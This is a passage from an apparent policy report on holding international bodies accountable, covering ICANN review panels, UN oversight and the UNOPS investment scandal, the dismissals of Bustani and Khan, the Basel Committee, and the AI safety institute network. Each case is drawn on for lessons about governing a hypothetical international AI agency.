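ICANN did what each ruling strictly required, but the only claimant in the table that got what it wanted, ICM, had a ruling that was only advisory. Four cases are too few to show that binding rulings work worse, and the difference probably lies in what the panels found. ICM's panel concluded that the board had already accepted the substance of the application, which left little to reconsider. The other three panels found faults in how ICANN had reached a decision, or failed to reach one, and ICANN could correct those faults without changing the outcome.

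The cases have also become slower, and later boards took much longer to respond. The board must consider a ruling at its next meeting "where feasible", but this rule does little if the board can then take almost two years to respond.

### The Standing Panel

A permanent pool of arbitrators, called the Standing Panel, was supposed to make cases faster and more consistent. ICANN's bylaws had called for one for over a decade before ICANN (2024) announced the first 12 members in September 2024. A group of seven community members recommended them from 99 applicants, and the board approved them. Until then, the parties had to find their own arbitrators, and nobody could use the right of appeal in the 2016 bylaws, because appeals go to the full Standing Panel.

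The members serve for five years, and ICANN can remove them only for corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. This protects them if they rule against the board. The board's role in appointing them is more troubling, because it confirms the people who will judge it. The bylaws forbid it to withhold confirmation unreasonably, but according to Domain Incite, ICANN ruled out a thirteenth candidate as "ineligible" without disclosing why. Murphy counted one African among the 12 members and nobody from Asia or Latin America, which is a narrow geographic mix for a group that interprets rules for a worldwide network.

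The permanent rules of procedure are also late. ICANN adopted interim rules in October 2018 and was still asking for public comment in July 2024 on parts of the permanent version, including how to choose panels and how long claimants have to file (ICANN's *Implementation Oversight Team Seeks Input on IRP Supplementary Procedures* (2024)). None of the four rulings in the table came from the new pool, so there is no good evidence yet that the pool saves time.

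### Whether a second decision is worth having

Critics such as Sophia Bekele, who led DCA's bid for .africa, argue that a finding of breach achieves little if the board can repeat its decision with better paperwork. In her CircleID article *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*, she points out that Afilias and DCA both proved breaches but neither got its domain. Bekele has an obvious interest in the argument, but the facts she relies on are not in dispute.

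The counterargument is that winning a case about procedure does not prove that the claimant should have won the domain. DCA's application might have failed even if the governments had explained their objection. Three arbitrators with legal training are also poorly placed to set the price of a domain or compare two technical bids. If they could replace the board's decision whenever it broke a rule, a company with good lawyers might win a valuable contract because a staff member forgot to publish a document.

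Global administrative law requires reasons and hearings partly because they can improve a decision, and the price-cap case suggests that they did. Before the ruling, staff had dropped the caps without a board decision. Afterwards, the board had evidence, gave Namecheap a chance to answer it and published its reasons, which anyone can now check against later .org prices. The .web ruling achieved less because, although the board finally answered a question it had avoided for years, outsiders had trouble learning why it answered as it did.

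The process has no reliable way to tell whether the board has honestly reconsidered a decision or only appeared to. A board that has defended a decision for years will find it embarrassing to admit that the decision was also wrong in substance. The panel could reduce this problem by setting a deadline for the new decision and checking it without making the claimant start another case. Where the breach leaves only one lawful outcome, the panel should be able to order it. If it is too late to put things right, compensation would at least give the claimant something, but the bylaws do not list damages among the panel's powers.

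### If the decision is to stop an AI training run

Delay did limited damage in the .web case because the domain kept its value while it was out of use. Verisign still wanted it ten years after the auction. A half-trained AI model would lose value over a delay that long.

Suppose an AI agency halted a training run in January 2027 and the developer challenged the order at once. At the pace of the .web case, the panel would rule in May 2029 at the earliest, and the agency's board would make a new decision in about April 2031. By then the developer's rivals would have released several generations of better models. Even a ruling within ICANN's six-month target could come too late to save the run. The agency could get its way even if it lost every case, so it would have little reason to follow its own rules.

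The ruling on interim relief would therefore decide most disputes. The developer could easily show harm that no later ruling would repair. But if the agency feared that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, an emergency arbitrator would hesitate to find that the balance of hardship tipped decidedly towards the developer. Under ICANN's test, the halt would usually stay in force, and a more alarming claim by the agency would be less likely to be examined in time.

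If people challenged the agency's permission for a risky model, the developer would go on training it during the case. If the developer published the model's weights, no ruling could recall them.

An AI agency would need a panel that could begin work within hours, with technically trained members already cleared to see secret evidence. The agency could have to prove to that panel, within perhaps two weeks, that its evidence met a written standard for a halt. If it failed, the panel should be able to lift the halt itself, because sending the decision back to the agency would prolong the harm under review. If the fault were purely procedural, such as failing to give reasons despite having good evidence, the agency could have three days to supply them while the halt continued. Arguments about compensation or how staff had handled the case could follow without a deadline.

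## Audit, investigation and the removal of leaders

Unlike ICANN's arbitrators, auditors and investigators can act without anyone bringing a claim, and they examine the conduct of an organization's staff as well as its decisions. At the UN they can uncover wrongdoing but cannot punish it. The executive head decides on punishment, and if the head is under suspicion, usually only member governments can act.

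### Who checks the money and who checks the people

External auditors tell an organization's members whether its accounts are accurate. Internal auditors are staff who test whether its controls work. Investigators establish whether a particular person broke the rules, and management normally decides whether to discipline that person.

Suppose the testing director of an AI agency buys computing time from a friend's company at twice the market price. External auditors might notice that the agency paid without seeking other bids. Internal auditors might find that the director could approve purchases alone. Investigators would establish whether the director had hidden the friendship, and the agency's head would decide whether to dismiss the director. If the head controlled all four stages and was involved in the deal, he or she could stop the case at any of them.

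The UN has four main oversight offices.

| Office | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | Whom it reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of Auditors (external audit) | General Assembly | The UN and the bodies it audits | General Assembly |
| Office of Internal Oversight Services, OIOS (internal audit and investigation) | Secretary-General, with the Assembly's approval | The UN | Secretary-General and General Assembly |
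| Joint Inspection Unit (reviews across the UN system) | General Assembly | The organizations it inspects | Those organizations and their governing bodies |
| Independent Audit Advisory Committee (advice on oversight) | General Assembly | The UN | General Assembly |

The Board of Auditors consists of the heads of three countries' national audit offices. According to a United Nations transcript (2026), France, China and Brazil shared the audits of the main development agencies for 2024. The Assembly's budget committee, ACABQ, reviews the Board's reports on 17 UN entities.

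The first three offices can inspect records and question staff, while the advisory committee has no investigative powers. None of the four can dismiss anyone or order an organization to change, so the head of an organization can delay a reform. But the heads of UN funds and programmes must report to the Assembly on what they have done about the auditors' recommendations, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of the recommendations of the Board of Auditors* (2025).

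The head of the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) has unusual protection. Under the 1994 General Assembly resolution that created the office, the head serves a single five-year term, and the Secretary-General can remove them only for cause and with the Assembly's approval.

### How UNOPS lost its money

The UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS) builds infrastructure and buys goods for governments and other UN bodies, and is funded by the fees they pay. Devex's *An inside look at the UNOPS scandal* describes how auditors and member states pressed it for years to lower its fees or return its surplus. UNOPS could resist because it relied on customers instead of donors and set its own budget.

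UNOPS put part of its surplus into S3i, an investment scheme meant to finance affordable housing and renewable energy. *Third-party review of effectiveness of the UNOPS oversight mechanisms* (2022), by the accounting firm KPMG, draws on internal documents and close to 100 interviews to describe how the investments were made. Grete Faremo, the executive director, approved them. Her deputy, Vitaly Vanshelboim, developed the projects, presented them to the review committee, sat on that committee and signed the contracts. Except for Faremo, every other member of the committee reported to him.

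Between 2018 and 2020 UNOPS invested $58.8 million in seven projects, all linked to one private group. UNOPS had no collateral for the loans. It also promised to help build 760,000 houses in five countries, which would have cost $19 billion even at the lowest price in its own papers.

| Date | What the overseers saw or did |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | A whistleblower complained of loans without competitive bidding and of a family link between the borrower and a group that had received a UNOPS grant. Internal auditors warned of transactions between related parties in the use of that grant |
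| July 2020 | External auditors criticized investments made "without any formal governance structure or framework" |
| July 2021 | External auditors warned that all seven projects depended on one group and drew attention to $22.2 million in provisions for losses |
| August and October 2021 | Internal investigators completed their two inquiries |
| December 2021 | UNOPS put Vanshelboim on leave after an OIOS investigation |
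| July 2022 | External auditors put total provisions and write-downs at $39 million |

The whistleblower's complaint came early enough to matter, because UNOPS approved $30 million of the loans on 22 March 2019 and another $20 million later. The complaint went first to OIOS, which passed it to UNOPS's own investigators, who had no authority to investigate the executive director or her deputy. OIOS did have authority over the deputy, but it told the UNOPS investigators that without better evidence "we can do nothing", and the case closed without either office investigating.

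The internal investigators also depended on the people they were meant to watch. Their director reported to Faremo. In January 2021, after Faremo received complaints about their inquiries, the investigators learned that they had to send communications about the investigations through UNOPS's top lawyer. The audit committee was no safeguard either, because Faremo appointed its members and their job was to advise her.

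The external auditors were more independent and did publish warnings, but only after UNOPS had paid out the money. They also gave the accounts an unqualified opinion every year, meaning that the figures fairly presented the organization's finances. UNOPS's *Report on the implementation of the recommendations* (2025) highlights the 2024 opinion as the thirteenth in a row, a run that includes every year of the scandal. The opinions may still have been correct, because an organization can report a reckless loan accurately. But a governing board that reads only the opinion will miss the warning in the longer report.

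UNOPS answers to an Executive Board of 36 governments, which it shares with two other UN agencies. In 2016 the board supported a fund for early-stage investments without seeing any targets for it, and it later approved a reserve for further S3i investments. In 2019 the Joint Inspection Unit recommended bringing the audit committee into line with accepted standards. The board treated the matter as closed, although KPMG considered the problems unresolved. KPMG attributed the board's weak oversight to structural problems, incomplete information from management and the limited time governments gave it.

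### Who answered for the losses

The scandal became public in 2022, and Faremo resigned. The board asked for outside reviews, and UNOPS commissioned KPMG. At a special session on the draft reviews, donor governments demanded that the UN punish wrongdoers and recover the money, according to Devex's *Donors demand accountability in UNOPS scandal*. KPMG never received OIOS's investigation report, an important document for its work.

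The UN dismissed Vanshelboim in January 2023, fined him a year's salary and ordered him to pay more than $63.6 million. He challenged the financial penalties before the UN Dispute Tribunal, which hears employment cases. According to the news report *UN tribunal orders ex-official to repay $58.8 million lost in bad deals*, the tribunal found in 2024 that he had committed fraud by leading UNOPS into deals with companies without disclosing his own dealings with their owner, and it set the repayment at $58.8 million. A United Nations summary of the judgment says he also exaggerated the urgency of the deals, concealed relevant information and played down colleagues' concerns.

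In October 2025 the United Nations Appeals Tribunal (2025) referred his appeal against that ruling to its full bench. The Executive Board had meanwhile asked UNOPS to consider whether to have Faremo investigated too.

The companies had repaid $6.2 million by November 2022, but an external auditor told the Executive Board in February 2026 that the organized recovery effort had recovered nothing by the end of 2024. ACABQ's *United Nations Office for Project Services budget estimates for the biennium 2026-2027* (2025) lists $9.57 million in spending on the affair by March 2025, including $5.69 million on recovering funds and $2.36 million on accountability and forensic reviews. UNOPS has moved its target date for the recovery effort from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027. Governments receive updates in closed briefings, so the public can't easily judge whether the lawyers are making progress.

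In August 2022, UNOPS adopted a new charter that gives its chief internal auditor unrestricted access to the board. But the old charter provided the same access, and KPMG found that UNOPS had not put it into practice. The chief auditor also still reports to the executive director. In a February 2026 statement, according to the United Nations transcript, the external auditor criticized UNOPS for doing too little to hold individuals responsible for $49.6 million in write-offs and provisions across 154 other projects, an average of about $322,000 per project.

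In August 2026 the current executive director of UNOPS, Jorge Moreira da Silva, told the board that the reform plan was complete. According to another transcript from the United Nations (2026), he asked the board to restore UNOPS's freedom to make multi-year investments, which had been on hold since 2022. UNOPS can reasonably argue that it needs working capital, since it often operates in war zones. The board could agree on condition that internal auditors report to it directly on every large investment, so that the board would not have to rely on management's account again.

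### Oversight when budgets are shrinking

Budget cuts can weaken oversight even when no auditor's post is abolished. For example, UNOPS suspended a review of its financial regulations until it knows the outcome of UN80, the reform and cost-cutting programme that the Secretary-General launched in 2025. The suspension delayed its response to an audit recommendation by about a year, from early 2026 to early 2027.

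UNOPS can pay for more oversight out of its fees. According to ACABQ, its budget for 2026 and 2027 is 11.9% higher in real terms than its spending in the previous two years, partly because of expanded compliance and oversight work. OIOS has no customers to charge and relies on the same member governments that are cutting UN budgets. If OIOS lost investigators, a weak complaint like the one in March 2019 would be even more likely to close without an inquiry.

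An AI agency could avoid some of this risk by guaranteeing its auditors and investigators a fixed share of its budget. At 2%, an agency with an annual budget of $500 million would have to give them $10 million a year. That amount would still fall if members cut the whole budget, so the founding instrument should also set a minimum sum.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects chemical weapons stockpiles and industrial plants. In 2000 its members renewed the term of its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, by acclamation. The new term would have run until May 2005, but in February 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the budget, asked him to resign. The Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* describes what followed.

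The United States accused Bustani of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damage to staff morale, among other failings. In March it put a no-confidence motion to the OPCW's Executive Council. Seventeen members voted for it, well short of the required two-thirds of the Council, while five voted against and 18 abstained. The United States then called for a special session of the full membership, where on 22 April 48 governments voted to dismiss Bustani immediately, seven voted against and 43 abstained.

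Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because a director-general was not a staff member and the dismissal was a political decision. It suggested he could have tried negotiation or arbitration. The staff rules required an internal appeal first, but Bustani would have had to take it to a council set up under his own former authority and then wait for his successor to decide.

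The tribunal rejected these objections. It held that a director-general is an international civil servant, and that ending the appointment early is an administrative decision even if the motives are political. The decision was open to review even though the organization's highest body had made it.

On the merits, the judges found the reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague", since the decision mentioned only a lack of confidence in Bustani. They reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organization's head, because officials would be exposed to pressure and political change if members could end the term whenever they liked. The judges accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after the accused had been able to mount a defence before an independent and impartial body, which Bustani had not been able to do.

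The tribunal set the dismissal aside in July 2003, nearly 15 months after the vote. Bustani had not asked for his job back. He received the pay he would have earned until May 2005, less what the OPCW had paid him when he left, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had claimed €1 million in moral damages, which he intended to give to the OPCW's programme of technical help for developing countries.

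The dismissed director-general had also alleged that the United States threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The tribunal did not rule on this because its other findings were enough to decide the case. Whether or not the allegation was true, the members that wanted a new director-general got one, and the OPCW as a whole paid the award, which was too small to deter a rich government from trying again.

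The judgment is also open to criticism. *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT*, a legal case note, points out that the head of an international organization is more than an employee. Governments may reasonably lose confidence in a head who has shown poor judgement but committed no misconduct, much as a parliament can remove a prime minister. Under the tribunal's reasoning, they can do little except wait for the head's term to end. That restriction may be justified at an inspectorate, where a head who follows the evidence will sooner or later anger a powerful member.

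### The dismissal of Karim Khan

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. Under Article 46 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, member governments can dismiss the prosecutor for serious misconduct or a serious breach of duty. More than half of all members must vote for dismissal, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

A junior lawyer at the International Criminal Court accused the prosecutor, Karim Khan, of a non-consensual sexual relationship, according to the South China Morning Post's *International Criminal Court members dismiss prosecutor Khan, insiders say* (2026). Khan denies the allegations. On 24 July 2026, after an investigation, 82 of the court's 125 members voted to remove him. They found that he had committed serious misconduct and a serious breach of duty, according to Xinhua's *ICC Prosecutor Karim Khan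 removed from office over alleged sexual misconduct* (2026). He was the first chief prosecutor the court's members had removed, as NPR's *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026) reported.

The political setting made a fair procedure especially important. In May 2024 Khan applied for arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and defence minister and for leaders of Hamas. The United States later imposed sanctions on him, and at the time of the vote it was campaigning to "dismantle" the court, according to AsiaOne's *ICC chief prosecutor removed from post over sexual misconduct allegations* (2026). Anyone who voted to dismiss Khan risked appearing to punish him for the warrants, but keeping him to avoid that impression risked telling staff that a prosecutor with powerful enemies could mistreat them.

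In Khan's case, unlike Bustani's, the treaty stated the grounds for removal, an investigation came before the vote, and the government most hostile to him had no vote because it is not a member of the court. Governments still made the final judgement. The disciplinary proceedings are confidential, which protects the complainant but prevents outsiders from checking whether the evidence supported the result. The process was also slow, with almost two years between the first reports of the allegations and the decision.

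### Making a head removable but independent

Members who cannot remove a head have little hold over one who abuses the office, but if one powerful member can arrange a removal, the head has good reason to avoid offending it. The UN Charter carries more of the first risk, because it lets the General Assembly appoint a Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation but contains no procedure for removal. Governments could refuse a second term, press for a resignation or perhaps claim that the power to appoint includes a power to dismiss. The OPCW, whose treaty also lacked a removal clause, made a similar claim about Bustani and lost. The IAEA's Statute has no removal clause either, whereas ICANN's Empowered Community can remove a director for any reason.

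Stated grounds for removal give a head some protection, since accusers must prove a specific failing. They work best if they are narrow, because a ground such as "poor leadership" would let a government present a policy disagreement as a personal fault. But a list limited to misconduct, incapacity and serious breach of duty would leave an ineffective head in office.

Someone outside the dispute also has to establish the facts. At UNOPS, investigators who worked for the executive director could not investigate her. Governments are poorly placed to do the job, because many will have a stake in the head's decisions. A panel of judges drawn by lot from a standing list would be harder to influence than one that members chose after the dispute began. If the panel found that none of the stated grounds for removal had been met, members should not vote on removing the head.

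The voting threshold could have changed the outcome in either case. The table applies three possible rules to both votes.

| Votes needed for removal | Bustani (48 for, 7 against, 43 abstaining) | Khan (82 of 125 members in favour) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes for and against | Removed | Removed, unless at least 42 members voted against |
| More than half of all members | Stays | Removed |
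| Two-thirds of all members | Stays | Stays, two votes short |

A rule that counts all members, including those that abstain, better protects a leader from a single powerful government, because that government must win active support from most of the others. The government that wanted Bustani removed only needed many of them to abstain, which is much safer for a small country than openly voting no. But requiring two-thirds of all members may protect leaders too much. It would have kept Khan in office even though 82 governments had concluded that he committed serious misconduct.

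A single term removes the temptation to please governments in return for reappointment, but it also removes their mildest sanction, which is declining to reappoint a disappointing head. The length of the term therefore matters. Khan's was nine years, and without a removal procedure the court's members might have had to wait until 2030 to replace him.

The head of an AI agency would need strong protection from the governments that host the leading developers. If the head halted an American company's training run, the United States might call a vote to dismiss them. Under the OPCW's approach, the vote could pass with support from fewer than half the governments present. Under a stricter procedure, judges would first have to find misconduct, and then more than half of all members would have to vote for removal. The judges could have 30 days to report, and could suspend the head in the meantime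 if there were strong evidence of bribery or interference with witnesses. A deputy would take over but could not lift the halt alone, so no one could restart the run quickly by making a false accusation.

None of these rules would stop a government from threatening to withhold its contribution, as Bustani said the United States had done. Founders could weaken that threat by capping each member's share of the budget and keeping a reserve. If no member paid more than 10% and the reserve equaled six months' spending, the reserve could replace the largest contributor's payments for at least five years.

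## Informal networks of officials: the Basel Committee and AI institutes

An international body can shape national laws without a treaty or any legal power. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a network of central bankers and bank supervisors, sets standards that its members write into their own countries' rules. Dismissing its chair would change little, because the officials who negotiate the standards hold their posts in national institutions. Government AI safety institutes cooperate in a similar but much looser network, which has so far worked mainly on testing methods.

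### Who sits on the Basel Committee and who oversees it

Central bank governors from ten leading economies and their partners set up the Committee in 1974, after the German bank Herstatt collapsed and left confusion about who would settle its debts. Its first agreement, in 1975, divided the supervision of international banks between home and host countries. The members called it a "concordat" to show that it lacked the force of a treaty, according to *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision*.

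The Basel Committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations* by KNF, the Polish financial regulator. Its *Charter* states that its decisions "do not have legal force". The Committee also has no legal personality, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* points out, so someone harmed by a Basel standard cannot sue it. Haiti's cholera victims faced a different obstacle, the UN's immunity from suit.

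Member institutions usually send a deputy governor or head of banking supervision to the Basel Committee, which decides by consensus. The Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision appoints the Committee's chair, approves changes to its charter and endorses its major decisions. The group's members run the institutions that sit on the Committee, so a deputy governor's work is reviewed by a panel that includes his or her own boss. This supervision is real because the group can reject a bad agreement, but its members are unlikely to challenge assumptions that central bankers share.

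### How a Basel standard becomes law

The Committee's best-known standards set how much capital a bank must have. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The basic requirement is 8% of a bank's assets, weighted for risk, so a risky loan needs more capital than a safe one.

Before it adopts a standard, the Committee must publish a draft and invite comments, normally for 90 days. It publishes the responses unless respondents ask for confidentiality. Once the members agree on a standard, they are committed to putting it into national law by a common deadline and to letting the Committee review the result. The charter sets no penalty for a member that fails to do so. In 2014 the Committee's reviewers rated the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, but the EU remained a full participant.

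The final part of Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, shows how much can happen after the members agree. The Committee consulted on its main elements from 2014 to 2016, and the governors endorsed the package in December 2017. One element, the output floor, limits how far large banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own risk models. If a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard weights but only €60 billion under its own models, it must use at least 72.5% of the standard figure, or €72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, it must then hold €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion.

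Members were originally due to apply the package from January 2022, a date the governors later put back by a year.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | US regulators propose rules that would raise large banks' capital requirements by an estimated 16% |
| 2024 | The Federal Reserve plans a smaller rise, of 9% for the very largest banks |
| January 2025 | The EU applies the package except the rules on trading losses |
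| June 2025 | The EU postpones the trading rules for a second time, to January 2027 |
| March 2026 | US regulators propose new rules that would slightly lower capital overall |
| June 2026 | The European Commission adopts a three-year measure to offset the trading rules' effect |
| December 2026 | The Federal Reserve is due to vote on the final US rules |

The two US estimates come from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) and cover different groups of banks. The 2023 proposal would have gone well beyond the Basel text, and it failed after opposition from Congress, the banking industry and some Federal Reserve governors, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). The regulators themselves forecast the fall in capital under the 2026 version, in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request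 comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), and took comments for three months. The final vote was scheduled for 10 December, according to Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026).

The European Commission feared that EU banks would lose business to competitors whose governments had not yet applied the trading rules. It had used up its power to postpone the rules, so it let affected banks apply a multiplier that cancels the increase in their capital requirements. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) called this a delay, which is close to its practical effect on those banks.

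The European Parliament and the EU's member governments had three months to oppose the measure and could ask for three more (MLex, *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission*, 2026). Their scrutiny was still under way in August, according to the EU's banking authority (EBA, 2026). The Commission also plans permanent changes to keep EU banks level with American ones (Wilkes, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, 2026). The EU also has to decide whether to keep the output floor, which the United States has rejected (Wilkes, *Europe's next chore*, 2026).

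### The accountability gap

Critics of such networks have three complaints. The first is that no single body takes a decision that a court can fully review. A judge cannot annul a Basel standard, because it has no legal force. A bank can challenge the national rule that copies the standard, but the court will ask whether the regulator stayed within its powers and followed its procedures. It will seldom ask why officials from 28 jurisdictions chose 72.5% instead of 80%.

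Critics also object that national legislatures see the agreement only when it is finished. By then, one country may have accepted a strict rule on mortgages in return for a lenient one on trading. If its parliament rejects the mortgage rule, it risks reopening the whole agreement, and the country's regulator will probably warn against rejecting it.

The third complaint concerns countries that are not members of the Basel Committee. Many of them adopt its standards because investors and foreign supervisors treat compliance as a sign that a country's banks are sound. The Committee consults their officials through a special group and a conference every two years, and lets some join its technical work as observers. But only members can withhold consensus. A supervisor from Kenya, which has no seat, can argue that a standard is unsuitable for small African banks but cannot block it.

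### Why defenders think national checks are enough

In *A New World Order* (2004), the international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter defended government networks as a way to solve shared problems without a world government. Officials from different countries can exchange information and agree on common rules quickly, while legal power stays with national institutions. A treaty organization would move power further from voters and might be immune from national courts. But Slaughter did not think existing networks were accountable enough. She wanted officials to answer at home for their international work as they do for their domestic work, and legislators to form networks of their own.

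The legal scholars Barr and Miller (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, applied a similar argument to Basel. They accepted that the Committee, a club of central bankers, has many of the features that critics of international law-making dislike, but argued that its procedures could serve as a model of more accountable law-making. The public can comment on the international draft and again when a national regulator proposes to adopt it. The regulator then has to defend its rule to its own legislature and courts. This two-stage process meets much of what is required under global administrative law before anyone has to obey the rule.

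Under this argument, each complaint also has an answer. Judges can review the national decision to adopt a standard, which is the only decision that binds anyone, and legislatures can reject a bargain they dislike. Countries outside the Committee can adopt a weaker standard, or none, if they are willing to accept the consequences.

Recent events in the United States support the first two answers. Congress and the banks forced regulators to withdraw their 2023 proposal for applying the finished agreement and start again. Barr, who as a scholar had described this kind of national check, led that proposal as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. The same events weaken the third answer, because the United States could depart from the standard and make Europe reconsider its rules, whereas a small country that departed from it would mostly worry its investors.

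National control also protects a country's own public better than it protects people abroad. If weaker American rules let a large bank fail, businesses in Kenya or Poland might lose credit, but they had no representation in Congress and little reason to know that a comment period was open. A network can therefore be fully accountable to each member's public and still neglect the harm that one member's choices cause abroad.

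### What comments changed in Basel II, and what they missed

Basel II, the agreement before Basel III, is a better test of whether consultation improves a standard. Its main innovation was to let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. The Committee published three drafts between 1999 and 2003 and adopted the final text in June 2004.

The Committee changed its draft in response to the comments. Banks objected to the proposed charge for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, computer failures and similar events. The Committee had intended the charge to make up about 20% of banks' minimum capital, but cut the target to 12%. After the German government complained that the draft would make loans to small firms more expensive, the Committee also lowered the capital banks needed for those loans.

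Both changes reduced requirements. They may have been justified, since small firms are less likely than large ones to fail all at once, so a portfolio of loans to them can be safer than it looks. But banks and borrowers had an immediate reason to comment and knew what they wanted, while taxpayers, who would pay for a rescue if requirements were too low, had no comparable lobby.

After years of comments on how to measure the risk of a loan, Basel II still set no minimum for liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets that a bank needs when it loses funding. The British mortgage lender Northern Rock exposed this gap. *The run on the Rock* (2008), a report by the House of Commons Treasury Committee, describes how the UK regulator approved the bank's use of Basel II models in June 2007. Northern Rock expected its capital requirement to fall and announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend.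 The markets it relied on for short-term funding froze in August, and in September depositors queued to withdraw their savings.

We cannot conclude from the 2008 crisis that Basel II caused the wider collapse, because many countries had only just adopted it and large American commercial banks were still following older rules. The American delay was partly due to national checks. A trial calculation in 2005 suggested that Basel II would reduce participating US banks' minimum capital by about 15% in total, which alarmed members of Congress and some regulators. The United States slowed its adoption, limited how far requirements could fall and kept a separate cap on banks' borrowing.

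The Committee later concluded that its old standards were too weak. Basel III raised the minimum for common equity, the most reliable form of capital, from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5%. It also introduced the first international liquidity requirements.

Consultation therefore works best against mistakes that hurt the people who comment. Barr and Miller were right that it gives outsiders real influence. To balance that influence, the Committee could pay independent experts to argue in every consultation for the people a lenient rule would harm. National legislatures could also question their officials before the final negotiation, while an objection could still change the agreement. Stewart (2006), in *U.S. Administrative Law*, explored a related "bottom up" approach, which uses national administrative law to make global regulators accountable.

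### The network of AI institutes

Ten founding members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya does not have a seat on the Basel Committee. China was not among the network's founders. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

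At the launch, the members published a mission statement and a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, in which they called for assessments to be transparent and reproducible, among other things. They have since run joint tests of AI models, including tests in several languages and tests of agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). These exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods, so they did not determine whether a developer could release a model.

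The AI institutes' mission statement is much less detailed than the Basel Committee's charter. It contains no voting rule, no duty to consult the public and no commitment to apply common standards. Members presumably proceed by agreement, and an institute can stay out of a project it dislikes. The network has no equivalent of the governors who oversee the Basel Committee, so as a whole it is not accountable to any particular person or body.

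Each institute answers to its own government. The British institute is part of a ministry whose head answers to Parliament, and the American one belongs to the Department of Commerce. In 2025, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name to reflect a narrower focus, and the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These changes show that governments can redirect their institutes quickly, but a common testing programme may therefore depend on the outcome of one country's election.

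The lack of formal checks does little harm while the network only compares methods. That could change without a new treaty, because the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. If the network agreed on a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the Commission began to treat it as the expected way to comply with the act, developers everywhere would have to run the test to sell in Europe. A company that the Commission fined could go to an EU court, but people harmed because the test was too easy probably could not. Governments outside the network would have had no say in the test's design.

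The members could prepare for this by adopting a consultation rule now. The institutes could start with the 45 days that the Basel Committee allows for technical amendments, since its normal 90 would be slow for AI. They should publish how a test works and what result would cause concern, but keep the questions secret so that developers cannot train models to pass. Each institute could also explain its position to its own legislature before the network recommends a test for use in regulation. None of this would require the members to give the network legal power.

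### The Paris Call

Governments and companies sometimes make joint promises without creating even a network to follow them up. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to have AI systems tested by outside parties "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

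The Paris Call has no account-holder in Bovens's sense. If a company released a model without outside testing, it could say that testing was not appropriate in that case, and nobody has the job of deciding whether that was true. Journalists and campaigners could still embarrass the company, and in some countries a consumer regulator might treat a broken public promise as misleading. The signatories could make such criticism much easier by publishing each year which models they had submitted for outside testing and why they had exempted the rest.

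## Withdrawal, suspension, expulsion and dissolution

A government that wants to leave a treaty organization has to follow legal rules, whereas a company can drop a promise it made in the Paris Call without notifying anyone. The other members may suspend or expel a government, or close the organization. These powers are a poor way to discipline the strongest members. When a strong member leaves, the organization usually survives with less money, and its rules no longer bind the country that left.

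### What the terms mean

Withdrawal, suspension, expulsion and dissolution are formal legal acts. An organization can also lose its funding, stop working or give way to a successor.

| Term | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | A member gives up its membership | That member |
| Suspension | A member loses rights, such as its vote, but keeps its membership and duties | The other members |
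| Expulsion | A member loses its membership against its will | The other members |
| Dissolution | The organization ceases to exist in law | Usually the members together |
| Defunding | The organization loses money but keeps its legal existence | Any member or donor |
| Dormancy | The organization exists on paper but does little or nothing | Nobody has to decide |
| Replacement | Another organization takes over some or all of the work | Usually the members of both |

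Suppose a country hid a large training run from an AI agency. If the other members suspended it, the country would lose its vote but would still have to admit inspectors. If they expelled it, the inspectors might have to leave. Expulsion could therefore help the country keep its training hidden, even though it looks like the harsher penalty.

### What treaties say about leaving

In *Terminating Treaties*, Helfer compares writing an exit clause to discussing divorce before a wedding. If governments leave exit terms out of a treaty, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies default rules. Under Article 54, a state can leave a treaty, or the parties can end it, either in the way the treaty provides or at any time if all the parties consent.

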